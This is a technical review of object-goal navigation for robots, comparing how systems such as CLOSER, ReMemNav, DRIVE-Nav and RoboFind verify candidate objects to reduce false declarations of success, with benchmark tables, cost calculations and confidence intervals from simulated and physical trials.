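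A list of look-alikes helps only if it includes the object actually in view and the detector scores that object higher than the target. If a sofa scores 0.80 as a bed and 0.75 as a sofa, AECNav ignores the view. Pooling can also combine evidence from different objects. AECNav merges detections less than 0.75 m apart, so it may count a chair's score toward a stool beside it. Zhang and colleagues name incorrect merging and persistent detection errors as main causes of ApexNav's remaining false positives.

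All these comparisons of pooling methods use homes that contain the target. ApexNav has a fallback that could matter a great deal in homes without the target. The system remembers candidates that scored below the threshold, and once it has nowhere left to explore, it heads for the one with the highest confidence. This can help the robot find a target that scored poorly, but if the target is absent, the robot goes to whichever other object the system rated most likely to be the target.

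## Second looks before stopping

Pooling detections does little to help when the detector mistakes a sofa for a bed from every angle. A verifier may do better, because a different model, or the same model given a more specific question, may recognise the sofa. Some verifiers also move the robot to a better view before deciding.

### From a trained classifier to vision-language models

In the MIT thesis *Success Classification for Object Navigation*, Yue (2022) examined one of the best systems of the time. Even the best systems then succeeded in fewer than one episode in three. Yue identified false detections as the main point of failure and added a trained classifier that checks for success when the agent tries to stop. The classifier compares an embedding of the camera view with an embedding of the target category. It predicted success better than simple baselines and a rule-based classifier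 did.

A VLM can check a candidate without special training, because a designer can ask it whether the object is a bed. It can also use the surroundings. *STRIVE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a painting of a plant, which a VLM can classify as decoration. Its verifier, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checks a candidate when the robot first detects it, and again from a better position if the first view was poor. To choose that position, the system works back from the object along the robot's route to it, considering a point every 0.25 m. It takes the first point from which more than 95% of the object should be visible and the object should look larger than before.

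More recent systems apply the same idea when a VLM steers the robot. In *HarnessVLN* (2026), the model can only request a stop, which the software carries out after checking the object's category and distance. *RoboFind* (2026) also treats a stop as a proposal for a verifier to check, though the verifier can make mistakes.

### A yes-or-no check and a check across several images

*ReMemNav* (Wu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses one VLM for both the first look and the second. At each decision, the robot takes six images in different directions and joins them into a panorama for the VLM, which picks a direction and indicates whether the target is visible. If the VLM reports the target, it receives only the image from that direction and has to answer yes or no. The robot begins its final approach only if both answers are positive, and otherwise keeps exploring. In one search for a sofa, a version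 without the second look stopped at a chair, while the full system rejected the chair and later reached a sofa.

With the small model Qwen3-VL-4B, the check raised success on HM3D v2 from 45.9% to 56.2%, far more than either of the system's other two components. A model can evidently correct many of its own mistakes when given a single image and a narrower question. SPL rose much less, from 21.0 to 21.8 out of 100, probably because the check also delayed some searches that would have succeeded anyway, for instance by rejecting a real sofa at first sight. If the searches that succeeded without the check had kept the same routes, the additional successes would have needed routes about 13 times as long as the shortest ones.

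Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIVE-Nav*, check each candidate in up to three images taken as the robot approaches it. For each one, the VLM receives the image, an outline of the candidate and the earlier images. It then chooses between three verdicts:

- "Completely sure" accepts the candidate at once.
- "Definitely not" rejects it at once, and the system records the place as a failed position.
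- "Uncertain" postpones the decision until the next image.

If the VLM has not rejected the candidate after three images, the system accepts it, so a look-alike that leaves the VLM uncertain every time always passes. This default suits a test that scores a false stop no worse than a timeout, but an owner who wanted few false reports would prefer that the system reject uncertain candidates. Gao and colleagues do not report testing that alternative.

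On the 3,000 HM3D-OVON episodes, the check raised success from 46.3% to 48.8%. To find targets that the detector misses, the system can also have the VLM reword the detector's query up to five times if the VLM classifies the target as in view. Each rewording is another opportunity for a false detection, but the check added a similar amount when rewording was used, raising success from 48.0% to 50.2%.

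The record of failed positions keeps the robot from judging the same sofa repeatedly, but it could also make a false rejection permanent. *C²Nav* (2026), a system for following written directions, can mark the place where it rejected a stop, so that the robot can return if later evidence suggests that moving on was a mistake.

### Why the gains differ

The benefit of a second look varies widely between systems.

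| System | What the experiment removed | Benchmark | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReMemNav | Yes-or-no check | HM3D v2 | 45.9% | 56.2% |
| STRIVE | VLM verification | HM3D | 72.1% | 79.6% |
| DRIVE-Nav | Check across images | HM3D-OVON | 48.0% | 50.2% |
| ERA | All target verification | HM3D v2 | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| ERA | Only the checks before stopping | HM3D v2 | 69.8% | 70.1% |

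The results for *ERA* seem to suggest that checks before stopping are almost useless. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *ERA* to navigate with distances estimated from colour images instead of a depth camera. They examined every step at which the robot was close enough to a candidate to consider stopping. At 97% of the steps where stopping would have failed, the candidate was the wrong object, so a good check could have prevented many errors.

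But the removed checks were geometric. One of them requires two views, from positions at least 18 cm apart, to agree on where the object's surface is. Such checks filter out some wrong objects. Near the goal, wrong objects accounted for 11.5% of the steps that passed the geometric checks and 32.7% of those that failed. But a wrong object, such as a sofa, can still pass if its surface appears in the same place from both positions. The system kept its evidence about the object's category, a running score similar to AECNav's, throughout the experiment. The experiment therefore shows that confirming a candidate's position adds little, but it does not test a second check of what the candidate is.

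None of these experiments shows how many false stops the check prevented or how many real targets it rejected. The success rate alone can't separate the two effects, because a verifier that prevented ten false stops and rejected ten real targets might leave the rate unchanged.

### How CLOSER judges a candidate

CLOSER, the system that Wu and colleagues tested on VLFM, treats a poor view as a separate problem from a wrong object. It replaces an existing system's stopping rule and leaves the exploration method unchanged. It works as follows:

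1. A detector reports a candidate. A tracking program follows it from image to image, and another model updates its outline.
2. CLOSER stores up to four views of the candidate. It admits a new image only if its embedding differs enough from those of the stored views. Once it has four, it keeps whichever four differ most from one another.
3. A VLM examines each stored view once and gives probabilities for three labels: yes, no and uncertain. It receives the whole image, so the surroundings can influence the answer.
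4. A small network combines the probabilities from all stored views into one verdict.
5. If the verdict is yes, the robot goes to the candidate and stops. If it is no, the robot resumes its search.
6. If the verdict is uncertain, another network plans a short path towards the candidate from its outline and the depth image. New views can change the verdict along the way, and the robot abandons the path once the verdict is yes or no.
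7. If the candidate is less than 1 m away and the verdict is still uncertain, the system has to choose between yes and no, and takes whichever scores higher.

The "uncertain" label depends only on the view. Wu and colleagues trained the VLM, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 78,350 views of detected candidates that a program had labelled. The program first checks whether the view is good enough. The candidate must fill at least 2% of the image and at least 40% of its bounding box, and must be no more than 3 m away on average. A candidate that fills little of its box is probably cut off or partly hidden. If the view fails any of these conditions, the program labels it "uncertain", even if the object is a real target.

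If all the conditions hold, the program checks the simulator's object labels. The view becomes a "yes" if at least 25% of the outlined pixels belong to the target category and a "no" if fewer than 5% do. The program discards views that fall in between. The table applies these rules to invented views from a search for a bed.

| View | Share of the image | Share of the box | Distance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
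| Bed across a large room | 1% | 70% | 5 m | Uncertain |
| Sofa across a large room | 1% | 70% | 5 m | Uncertain |
| Sofa behind a table | 6% | 30% | 2 m | Uncertain |
| Sofa in full view | 15% | 70% | 2 m | No |
| Bed in full view | 20% | 75% | 2 m | Yes |

The robot can improve all three measurements by moving, so the label also indicates when another view is likely to help. But the rules measure only geometry, so a plant with thin branches may fill less than 40% of its box even in a clear view, while an ambiguous daybed 2 m away meets every condition.

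Clear views of look-alikes are scarce in ordinary training images, and poor views of them are even scarcer. Wu and colleagues therefore included 18,320 rendered images, including some of sofas for searches in which the target was a bed. They also trained the VLM to write a short reason before each label. Together, these changes raised the share of poor views that it correctly labelled "uncertain" from about 67% to 78%.

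The network that combines the views was trained on 8,070 image sequences. If a sequence contained at least one good view, its label came from the good views alone, so the network learned to let one clear image of a sofa outweigh three distant images that might show a bed.

### A search for a sofa

Wu and colleagues illustrate the process with a search for a sofa. At step 34, the robot detects a candidate, but the view is too poor to judge, so the verdict is "uncertain" and the robot moves closer. At step 37, a new image shows that the candidate is a bed, the verdict changes to "no", and the robot resumes its search.

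The robot detects another candidate at step 63, and the verdict is again "uncertain". It approaches and stores another view at step 72, but the verdict remains "uncertain". A further view at step 75 changes the verdict to "yes". The robot stops, and the episode succeeds.

A verifier that could answer only yes or no would have had to decide at steps 34 and 63. It could have ended the search at a bed by wrongly accepting the first candidate, or sent the robot away from a real sofa by wrongly rejecting the second.

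### The same episodes with different verifiers

Wu and colleagues ran VLFM with five stopping rules on the same 1,000 HM3D v2 episodes. In the version with an "uncertain" label but no approach, VLFM kept exploring, and the verifier got a better view only if exploration happened to provide one. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. Declared successes here are correct stops plus false stops.

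| Stopping rule | Success | False stops | False rejects | Other failures | False share of declared successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM's own | 63.6% | 19.4% | 13.8% | 3.2% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini, yes or no | 64.9% | 11.2% | 12.1% | 11.8% | 15% |
| Local VLM, yes or no | 64.4% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 7.8% | 17% |
| Uncertain label, no approach | 65.3% | 8.7% | 15.1% | 10.9% | 12% |
| Full CLOSER | 66.1% | 6.4% | 9.3% | 18.2% | 9% |

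Every verifier reduced false stops, and the full system reduced them by two thirds. Under VLFM's own rule, nearly one in four declarations of success was false, compared with one in eleven under CLOSER.

When the robot did not approach the candidate for a better look, the "uncertain" label prevented more false stops than either yes-or-no verifier, but it led to more false rejects than any other rule. VLFM often steered the robot away before it got a good view of the candidate, so the robot abandoned real targets. When the robot did approach, false rejects fell from 15.1% to 9.3%, and false stops fell further too.

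Some of the false rejects may have occurred without the verifier too but gone uncounted, because an episode with both errors counts only as a false stop. Suppose VLFM abandons the real bed and later stops at a sofa. If a verifier rejects the sofa and time runs out, the episode counts as a false reject instead. Preventing false stops can therefore raise the false-reject count even when the robot treats the real target no differently.

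The drop in false stops from 13.6% to 8.7% reflects extra views as well as the added "uncertain" label. The local yes-or-no verifier uses only its first view, whereas the version with the "uncertain" label can combine up to four. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, was slightly more accurate on single views than CLOSER's own VLM when given all three labels (82.4% against 80.7%). Combining views raised CLOSER's accuracy to 86.1%. A current general-purpose model that could also move the robot might well do better than CLOSER, but Wu and colleagues did not test one.

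### Why success barely rises

CLOSER reduced false stops and false rejects by a combined 17.5 percentage points, but its success rate rose by only 2.5 points, or about 14% of that reduction. For each of the other three verifiers, the gain in success was between 13% and 18% of the reduction in stopping errors.

VLFM seldom ran out of time under its own stopping rule, largely because it usually stopped at something first. With a verifier, the robot leaves the sofa and keeps looking for a bed, but it has the same exploration method and only what remains of its 500 steps. Approaching an uncertain candidate uses up some of those steps.

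The 18.2% of "other failures" combines episodes in which the robot never detected a real target, ran out of time before deciding on a candidate, or got stuck after a collision. Wu and colleagues do not report the share of each. If the robot never detected a real target in most of these episodes, better exploration or a longer time limit would turn more of the prevented false stops into successes.

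CLOSER also improved the success rates of seven other systems. The average gain across all eight systems and three benchmarks was 3.6 points. ApexNav, which already combines evidence from several views, gained the least, between 0.7 and 1.8 points. Published counts of false stops with and without CLOSER exist only for VLFM, so CLOSER's effect on false stops in the other seven systems is unknown.

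These gains are smaller than the differences between laboratories' results. Huang and colleagues measured a 68.2% success rate for unmodified VLFM on HM3D v2, higher than the 66.1% that Wu and colleagues measured with CLOSER. A difference of a few points between two papers is therefore weak evidence about a verifier, and only comparisons within one experiment are informative.

### When a false report costs more than a failure

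When a robot falsely reports success, its owner may walk to another room only to find it standing beside a sofa. Such an owner may prefer a robot that reports failure. To express this preference, let a correct find earn 1 point, a false one lose c points, and every other ending earn 0. The table gives the total score for 100 searches under each rule.

| Stopping rule | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 9 |
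|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM's own | 64 | 44 | 5 | −111 |
| GPT-4o-mini, yes or no | 65 | 54 | 31 | −36 |
| Local VLM, yes or no | 64 | 51 | 24 | −58 |
| Uncertain label, no approach | 65 | 57 | 39 | −13 |
| Full CLOSER | 66 | 60 | 47 | 9 |

In the c = 0 column, which corresponds to success rate, the five rules score almost the same. If a false report subtracts three times as much as a correct find adds, CLOSER's total is about nine times that of VLFM's own rule. At c = 9, the value suggested earlier for a box of medicine, only the full system scores above 0, the score of a robot that never declares success. Its margin is small because 91% of its declarations are correct and it needs 90% to break even.

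This calculation assumes that the owner learns the search has failed. In the standard task, a robot that runs out of time reports nothing, so the designer of a real robot would have to add a message. Under CLOSER, about 27% of these episodes ended in a false reject or another failure, although every home contained the target. After any of these failures, the robot could truthfully report "I did not find a bed", but a report that the home had no bed would be a false NOT-FOUND.

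The forced choice at close range also suits some owners better than others. CLOSER had to use it in 9.8% of episodes, and about one in five such decisions on initially uncertain candidates was wrong. Guessing may be reasonable when the robot is looking for a mug, but when it is looking for medicine, it could instead reject any candidate it still can't identify from less than 1 m away, though this would cause more false rejects.

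### Sofas, stools and sinks

Some look-alikes remain difficult even after a second look. The table lists Wu and colleagues' per-candidate rates for objects that the detector mistook for the target, and adds the two kinds of verifier.

| Mistake by the detector | Detector alone | Yes-or-no verifier | CLOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa taken for a bed | 79.2% | 53.1% | 35.4% |
| Stool taken for a chair | 70.6% | 45.3% | 28.8% |
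| Sink taken for a toilet | 64.8% | 42.7% | 27.1% |
| All other mistakes | 46.3% | 30.2% | 19.6% |

CLOSER more than halved every rate but still accepted over a third of the sofas. The "uncertain" label and the approach help when a sofa looks like a bed only from a distance, but not when it still looks like one from 1 m away. The definition of the category can also be a problem. Zhu and colleagues found that their verifier sometimes accepted a sofa bed in a search for a bed, which some owners would count as a success.

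Wu and colleagues describe two other causes of the remaining errors. The tracking program sometimes switches from one object to a similar one beside it, so the decision is based on views of both. In other cases, something still blocks the view when the robot is within 1 m, and the robot has to decide on poor evidence.

### What a second look costs

The robot has to travel to get many of its better views. Wu and colleagues compared several ways of getting these views, using candidates whose first verdict was "uncertain". A candidate counts as resolved if the system reached the correct verdict before it was forced to choose.

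| How the robot gets more views | Resolved correctly | Look-alikes rejected | Extra distance | Forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks around without moving | 32.4% | 26.1% | 0 m | 0% |
| Heads straight for the candidate | 61.7% | 54.3% | 2.84 m | 37.6% |
| Goes to one better viewpoint, as in STRIVE | 70.2% | 63.8% | 2.21 m | 25.4% |
| Follows CLOSER's planned path | 83.6% | 78.4% | 1.69 m | 12.7% |

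Looking around from the same spot resolved only a third of the candidates, as expected if errors repeat at nearby positions. CLOSER's path network learned from expert routes that stay well away from walls, so walls are less likely to block the view. The average detour is equivalent to about seven forward steps.

The detours did not lower the average efficiency score. VLFM's SPL rose from 32.5 to 34.1 with CLOSER because more searches succeeded and their routes were about as efficient as before. But SPL does not reflect the length of failed searches. A search that would have ended early at a sofa without CLOSER may now continue for hundreds of steps and still fail. Wu and colleagues do not report the average length of all episodes, which would show how much longer searches took.

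Computing time depends mostly on the model. CLOSER takes 0.28 seconds per stored view on a data-centre graphics processor and uses about 17 GB of the processor's memory. GPT-4o-mini took 1.38 seconds per query over the internet and cost 41 cents per 1,000 queries. ReMemNav's check adds about 2.8 seconds whenever the VLM reports the target, and DRIVE-Nav's takes about 3 seconds on the computer that controls its physical robot. These checks run only when there is a candidate, so they slow the robot much less than querying a VLM at every step would.

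### Verifiers in a home without the target

All the simulated tests of verifiers described here use episodes that are supposed to contain the target, so CLOSER's 6.4% does not estimate how often it would declare success when searching for a bed in a home without one.

The rates per candidate are a better guide, because a sofa looks the same whether or not there is a bed in the next room. Suppose a home has no bed but has three sofas that the detector mistakes for beds. If the verdicts were independent, the robot would accept at least one sofa 99% of the time with the detector alone, 90% with the yes-or-no verifier and 73% with CLOSER. If the sofas were so alike that the robot accepted either all or none of them, those figures would stay at the per-candidate rates of 79%, 53% and 35%. The real figures are probably somewhere in between, so even with the best of these verifiers, the robot could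 often end such a search with a false declaration.

The robot may also judge the same sofa more than once. CLOSER starts with no stored views each time it begins tracking an object, and its published procedure has no step for remembering rejected objects. Unless the navigation system keeps its own record, the robot could reject a sofa at step 50 and accept it at step 300.

A robot that correctly rejected all three sofas would still search until time ran out, because CLOSER's "no" applies to one candidate, and neither CLOSER nor the systems it was added to can conclude that the home has no bed. Adding a NOT-FOUND answer would require a measure of how thoroughly the robot has searched. A verifier that rejects real targets, as the most cautious check in Paul and colleagues' search of stored images did, would make that answer less reliable.

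## Trials on physical robots

Physical robots face problems that simulators mostly leave out, such as motion blur, noisy depth readings and mirrors. Physical trials also have no database of object labels, so a person usually judges whether the robot has reached the right object. This avoids the labelling errors that distort the simulated audits. But each search takes minutes and needs supervision, so most robot studies include only a few dozen searches.

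### Six real homes in 2022

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, by Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, compared three systems in six unfamiliar homes. A wheeled Stretch robot ran 60 episodes with each system, looking for a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. The success rate was 90% for a modular system with a learned exploration strategy, 80% for one that always went to the nearest unexplored area, and 23% for an end-to-end policy. In simulation, the rates were 81%, 78% and 77%.

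One reason for the gap is that object recognition transfers poorly between real and simulated images. The researchers measured it by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. A detector trained on photographs scored 0.50 on real images and 0.35 on simulated ones, while one trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. The modular systems could use the photograph-trained detector unchanged, but the end-to-end policy also takes in the raw images. The version of that policy with the best simulated score succeeded in 8 of 10 episodes in a scanned copy of one home and in none of the same ten in the real home.

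The causes of failure also differed between simulation and the real homes. Giving the better modular system correct object labels raised its simulated successes from 733 to 843 in 1,093 episodes, so recognition errors accounted for about 10% of episodes. (The simulator's own score was 67%. The 81% success rate also counts 157 episodes in which the robot reached a valid object that lacked a label.) In the real homes, recognition errors caused none of this system's six failures. Five came from the depth camera and one from poor exploration. The researchers conclude that flaws in the scans make some objects harder to recognise in simulation than in reality, which suggests that simulated audits may overstate false stops at common furniture.

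The other modular system used the same detector, but recognition errors caused three of its twelve failures. In those episodes it was searching for a television once and a bed twice, and the better system found all three from the same starting points. Two of the three episodes ended after 136 and 133 steps, well short of the 200-step limit, with few collisions. This is consistent with a false stop, but the published results don't include how each episode ended. The systems differed only in how they explored, so the robot's route evidently affected whether a detection error made the search fail.

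Mirrors cause a different kind of error. In one home, a reflection added a second bed to the robot's map. The detector had correctly recognised a bed in the image, so a second check of the category would probably not have revealed the error.

### False stops with a wider range of targets

Later trials with more kinds of object had many more false stops. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) ran 66 searches with Spot, a four-legged robot, on part of a university floor. The eleven targets ranged from a fridge to a whiteboard marker. The robot succeeded in 30 searches, stopped at the wrong object in 15 and timed out in 14. It entered an off-limits area in five others, and in the remaining two an operator stopped it before it walked into a glass wall. False stops ended 23% of searches, and a third of the 45 declared successes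 were false.

In simulation, this system required a confidence above 0.5 from each of two detectors. On the robot, blurred and distorted images made the detectors miss even large rubbish bins, so Chua and colleagues lowered the thresholds to 0.3 and 0.35. The lower thresholds probably also made the detectors accept more look-alikes, but the team did not compare false stops at the two settings.

Five of the 15 false stops happened in the six searches for a projector. If the robot made the same mistake each time, those five errors are hardly more informative than one.

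Other real-world trials didn't count false stops separately. *OpenGuide* (2025), a search system for people with visual impairments, succeeded in 26 of 48 trials. In 11 of the failures, the robot misidentified or missed a target. In *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (2025), incorrect detections made up 33% of the listed causes of failure in real buildings and 21% in simulation. The real robot often mistook posters for signs or room labels. These percentages could come from as few as 5 of 15 causes and 3 of 14, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

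### Checking a personal object before reporting it

A person who is blind or has low vision often can't look to see whether the robot has found the right thing. *RoboFind* describes a system for such users that searches for one particular possession, such as the user's own umbrella. It works as follows:

1. The user films the object with a phone in four guided recordings. The system selects up to eight reference images from them.
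2. A four-legged robot receives a short description, such as "black umbrella", and the end-to-end policy Uni-NaVid steers it.
3. If the policy's output consists only of stop actions three times in a row, the robot halts and the system treats the object in view as a candidate.
4. A detector looks for the category in the camera image. If it finds nothing, the system rejects the candidate. Otherwise, the system crops the most confident detection and converts it into an embedding.
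5. The system compares this embedding with those of the reference images. The highest similarity, S, must be at least 0.6.
6. If the object normally stays in one place, such as a chair at a particular desk, a stored landmark must also be visible.
7. If the candidate passes, the phone reports "Found". Otherwise, the robot turns, clears the policy's history and resumes its search.

With all vectors scaled to length 1, the similarity is

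S = maxᵢ (e · rᵢ)

where e is the candidate's embedding and rᵢ is that of reference image i. One good match is therefore enough.

The researchers ran two trials for each of ten objects. For each trial, they also worked out what would have happened if the robot had accepted its first candidate. For six of the objects, they ran separate trials in which GPT-6 Astra steered the robot and the first stable stop counted as the answer.

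| System | Trials | Successes | False successes | Timeouts | Mean time to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate, ten objects | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 160 s |
| RoboFind, ten objects | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 | 226 s |
| First candidate, six objects | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 177 s |
| GPT-6 Astra alone, six objects | 12 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 135 s |
| RoboFind, six objects | 12 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 225 s |

Astra's count of false successes should probably be six, not seven. In the seventh failure, the robot spent much of the run turning on the spot and never settled on a candidate, so it made no false declaration.

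The comparison with the first candidate is convincing because both outcomes come from the same run. Of the 15 trials in which the first candidate was wrong, RoboFind succeeded in 12 and timed out in two. It also succeeded in all five trials in which the first candidate was right.

The 75% false-success rate isn't comparable with the rates from ObjectNav. The navigation policy had no information about its target except that it was a black umbrella, and some test areas contained another object of the same kind. Stopping at the wrong umbrella is a false success in these trials but would be a correct stop in ObjectNav. The same applies to Astra if it had only a description of the object, but the paper does not specify whether it also received the reference images.

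The evidence that RoboFind makes fewer false declarations than Astra is stronger than the evidence that it finds more objects. If the two were equally likely to succeed, a gap as large as RoboFind's 10 successes to Astra's 5 would arise by chance about 9% of the time. If they were equally likely to declare success falsely, a gap as large as 0 false successes to 6 would arise only about 1% of the time.

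### Where the check failed, and what it cost

Across the 20 trials, the verifier checked 48 candidates. It accepted 17 correct objects and one wrong one, a brown chair with a similarity of 0.672. It rejected 27 wrong objects and three correct ones. The correct ones included a suitcase at 0.507, in a search that then timed out, and a garden chair at 0.458, which the robot found again later. No single threshold could have classified the brown chair, suitcase and garden chair correctly, because the brown chair had the highest score. The landmark check passed all 12 times the system used it, including for the brown chair, so these trials provide no evidence that it helps.

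The checks took little time. Successful searches lasted 226 seconds on average. The robot took 78 seconds to reach its first candidate, 5 seconds in total to verify candidates, and 36 seconds to turn after rejecting them. It spent most of the remaining 107 seconds searching further. On average, the robot travelled 7.4 m, compared with 2.4 m to the first candidate.

The researchers report no trials in which the object was missing. In that case, the robot would keep proposing candidates until one passed or the mission ended. The verifier accepted one of 28 wrong candidates, or 3.6%. If a search for a missing umbrella produced six candidates and the verdicts were independent, the chance of a false "Found" would be about 20%. Because only 28 wrong candidates were tested, the data are compatible with a chance anywhere from 4% to 69%. The phone can also display "Search failed", but it has no separate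 message for an object that isn't there.

### Why a failed check is weak evidence of absence

A verifier that rarely accepts the wrong object may often miss the right one. *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors on a Spot robot that remembers where it has seen objects and returns to look for them. To accept an object, its verifier, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, had to report with at least 0.85 confidence that the target was visible and give direct visual evidence.

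The robot was placed at 16 positions for each of four targets, and four cameras each took one image per position, for a total of 256. The target was visible in 63 of these images. The verifier accepted none of the other 193, but it missed the target in 21 of the 63.

| Target | Images that showed it | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Blue office chair | 15 | 10 |
| Red stool | 16 | 10 |
| Person | 16 | 1 |
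| Orange traffic cone | 16 | 0 |

The miss rate averages one third but varies widely between objects. If the target has an even chance of being there, one failed check lowers that chance to 25% at the average miss rate, but only to 40% for the blue chair. For the cone, a failed check would be strong evidence of absence.

Shrote and colleagues repeated the test on the same images with broader descriptions of the targets. The verifier recognised the target in 11 of the 21 images where it had previously missed it. But when the query was "find the chair" rather than a description of the blue office chair, it accepted a different chair in one image. The earlier absence of false positives therefore depended partly on the wording. The test was probably also easy, since most of the 193 images presumably contained nothing that closely resembled the target.

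Looking again from the same place helped little. The robot left and returned six times to each of eight viewpoints from which a target was visible, and the verifier gave the same answer in 36 of 40 pairs of consecutive visits. The researchers then removed the objects and repeated the visits. The verifier correctly rejected all 48 new images, but it had also rejected all six images from each of the three blue chair viewpoints while the chair was there.

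This makes it risky to declare an object absent after a fixed number of failed checks. The verifier missed the target in 54% of the visits made while it was present. If those misses had been independent, six in a row would lower a 50% chance that the target was present to 2.5%. But six misses in a row occurred at three of the eight viewpoints with the target present and at all eight with it removed. At those rates, the same six misses would lower the 50% chance only to 27%. The researchers chose the viewpoints deliberately, so 27% is not a general estimate, but it shows that assuming independence can greatly understate the chance that the target is present.

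More varied evidence did not solve the problem either. The robot still wrongly gave up on the blue chair when the rules counted only failed checks from different positions. When given an earlier image of the target beside the current one, the verifier accepted none of the 12 comparisons in which the target was present.

Their system therefore looks elsewhere after failed checks, but does not conclude that the object has gone. After one failed return visit, the robot no longer heads for the remembered place, but it keeps the memory and uses it again if it later sees the object there. With the stool removed, the system chose to explore elsewhere from all three starting positions, while a version that kept no record of earlier failures chose the old location each time. These trials ended when the robot chose its next destination, so it never made a final report about the missing stool.

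### Finds that an operator confirms

ECROM, the search memory by Wang and colleagues, also avoids treating every missing detection as evidence of absence. It uses repeated tours to estimate θ, the share of tours on which an object is on a given patch of surface. After each tour, it multiplies the plausibility of every possible value of θ by

1 + θ · c · (Λ − 1)

where c is the share of the patch that the robot saw. Λ is the probability of the detector's response if the object is visible, divided by its probability if it isn't. For the lowest detector scores, Λ was about 0.11 in the researchers' calibration data. If the robot saw the whole patch and got such a score, the hypothesis that the object is there half the time becomes 0.56 times as plausible, relative to the hypothesis that it is never there. If the robot saw only a fifth of the patch, the factor is 0.91, and if it saw none, the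 factor is 1.

During a search, ECROM uses the rule described earlier to lower the weights of places after failed looks. In the 22 simulated searches for absent objects, which all counted as failures, it travelled the full 120 m allowed every time. Four simpler memories stopped after 58 to 81 m on average because they had no candidate places left.

The researchers also ran 45 searches with a Stretch robot on an office floor of about 500 m², 15 with each of three memories. The robot succeeded in 14 searches with ECROM, and in 10 and 11 with the other two. A search counted as a success if the detector responded to an inspected view and an operator confirmed the target.

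Operator confirmation can hide false declarations from the success rates. Suppose a robot detects the wrong mug, the operator rejects it, and the robot then finds the right one. The trial counts as a success, although the robot would have falsely declared success without the operator. A system with a poor detector could therefore have a high success rate.

In these trials, the operator never rejected a detection. If the operator was always right, all 35 detections that ended a search were correct, and the robot would have done equally well without the operator. But the operator decided both when a search ended and whether it counted as a success, and the researchers describe no separate check of the outcomes. In the RoboFind trials, people judged the outcomes independently of the system's verifier.

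The researchers report no robot trials with missing objects. When an object is missing, the robot has to inspect all 20 views in its budget, compared with an average of 4.7 views per search with ECROM. Across the three memories, the robot inspected roughly 310 views without a detection, which is compatible with a false-detection rate of up to 1.2% per view. If errors are independent, a 20-view search at that rate would end in a false find 22% of the time. Even a trial record with no false finds therefore doesn't rule out frequent ones in homes without the target.

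### How precise the robot results are

Two robot tests included absent targets and recorded a final answer. Koh and colleagues ran five trials in which the target was missing, and their robot arm correctly grasped nothing in all five. They caution that so few trials can't give a precise success rate. Paul and colleagues tested methods on images from a robot's earlier tour, and the best method wrongly reported one of 15 absent objects as present.

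The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for the main results, calculated by Wilson's method, which Koh and colleagues also used. For an observed share p in n trials, with z = 1.96, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Count | 95% interval | Absent targets in the robot tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six homes, better modular system: failures from recognition errors | 0 of 60 | 0–6% | No |
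| Spot on a university floor: false stops | 15 of 66 | 14–34% | None reported |
| RoboFind: successes | 17 of 20 | 64–95% | None reported |
| RoboFind: false successes | 1 of 20 | 1–24% | None reported |
| First candidate: false successes | 15 of 20 | 53–89% | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra alone: successes | 5 of 12 | 19–68% | None reported |
| Spot's verifier: visible targets missed | 21 of 63 | 23–46% | Yes, but with no final report |
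| ECROM: successes with an operator | 14 of 15 | 70–99% | None reported |
| Robot arm: correct refusals to grasp | 5 of 5 | 57–100% | Yes, all five |
| Search of stored images: false finds | 1 of 15 | 1–30% | Yes, all 15 |

The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula assumes independent trials and these studies reused objects and rooms. The intervals also don't apply to other homes, detectors or kinds of object. Some systems have had only a hardware demonstration. For example, Wu and colleagues showed CLOSER on a four-legged robot.

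More precise results would take a lot of robot time. To distinguish a 5% rate of false declarations from a 10% rate with reasonable reliability, researchers would need about 430 searches with each of two systems. At the 15 minutes per episode that Gervet and colleagues report, those searches would take about 215 hours in total. Showing that one system falsely declares success in fewer than 5% of searches for missing objects would take at least 73 such searches, even if the system made no errors.
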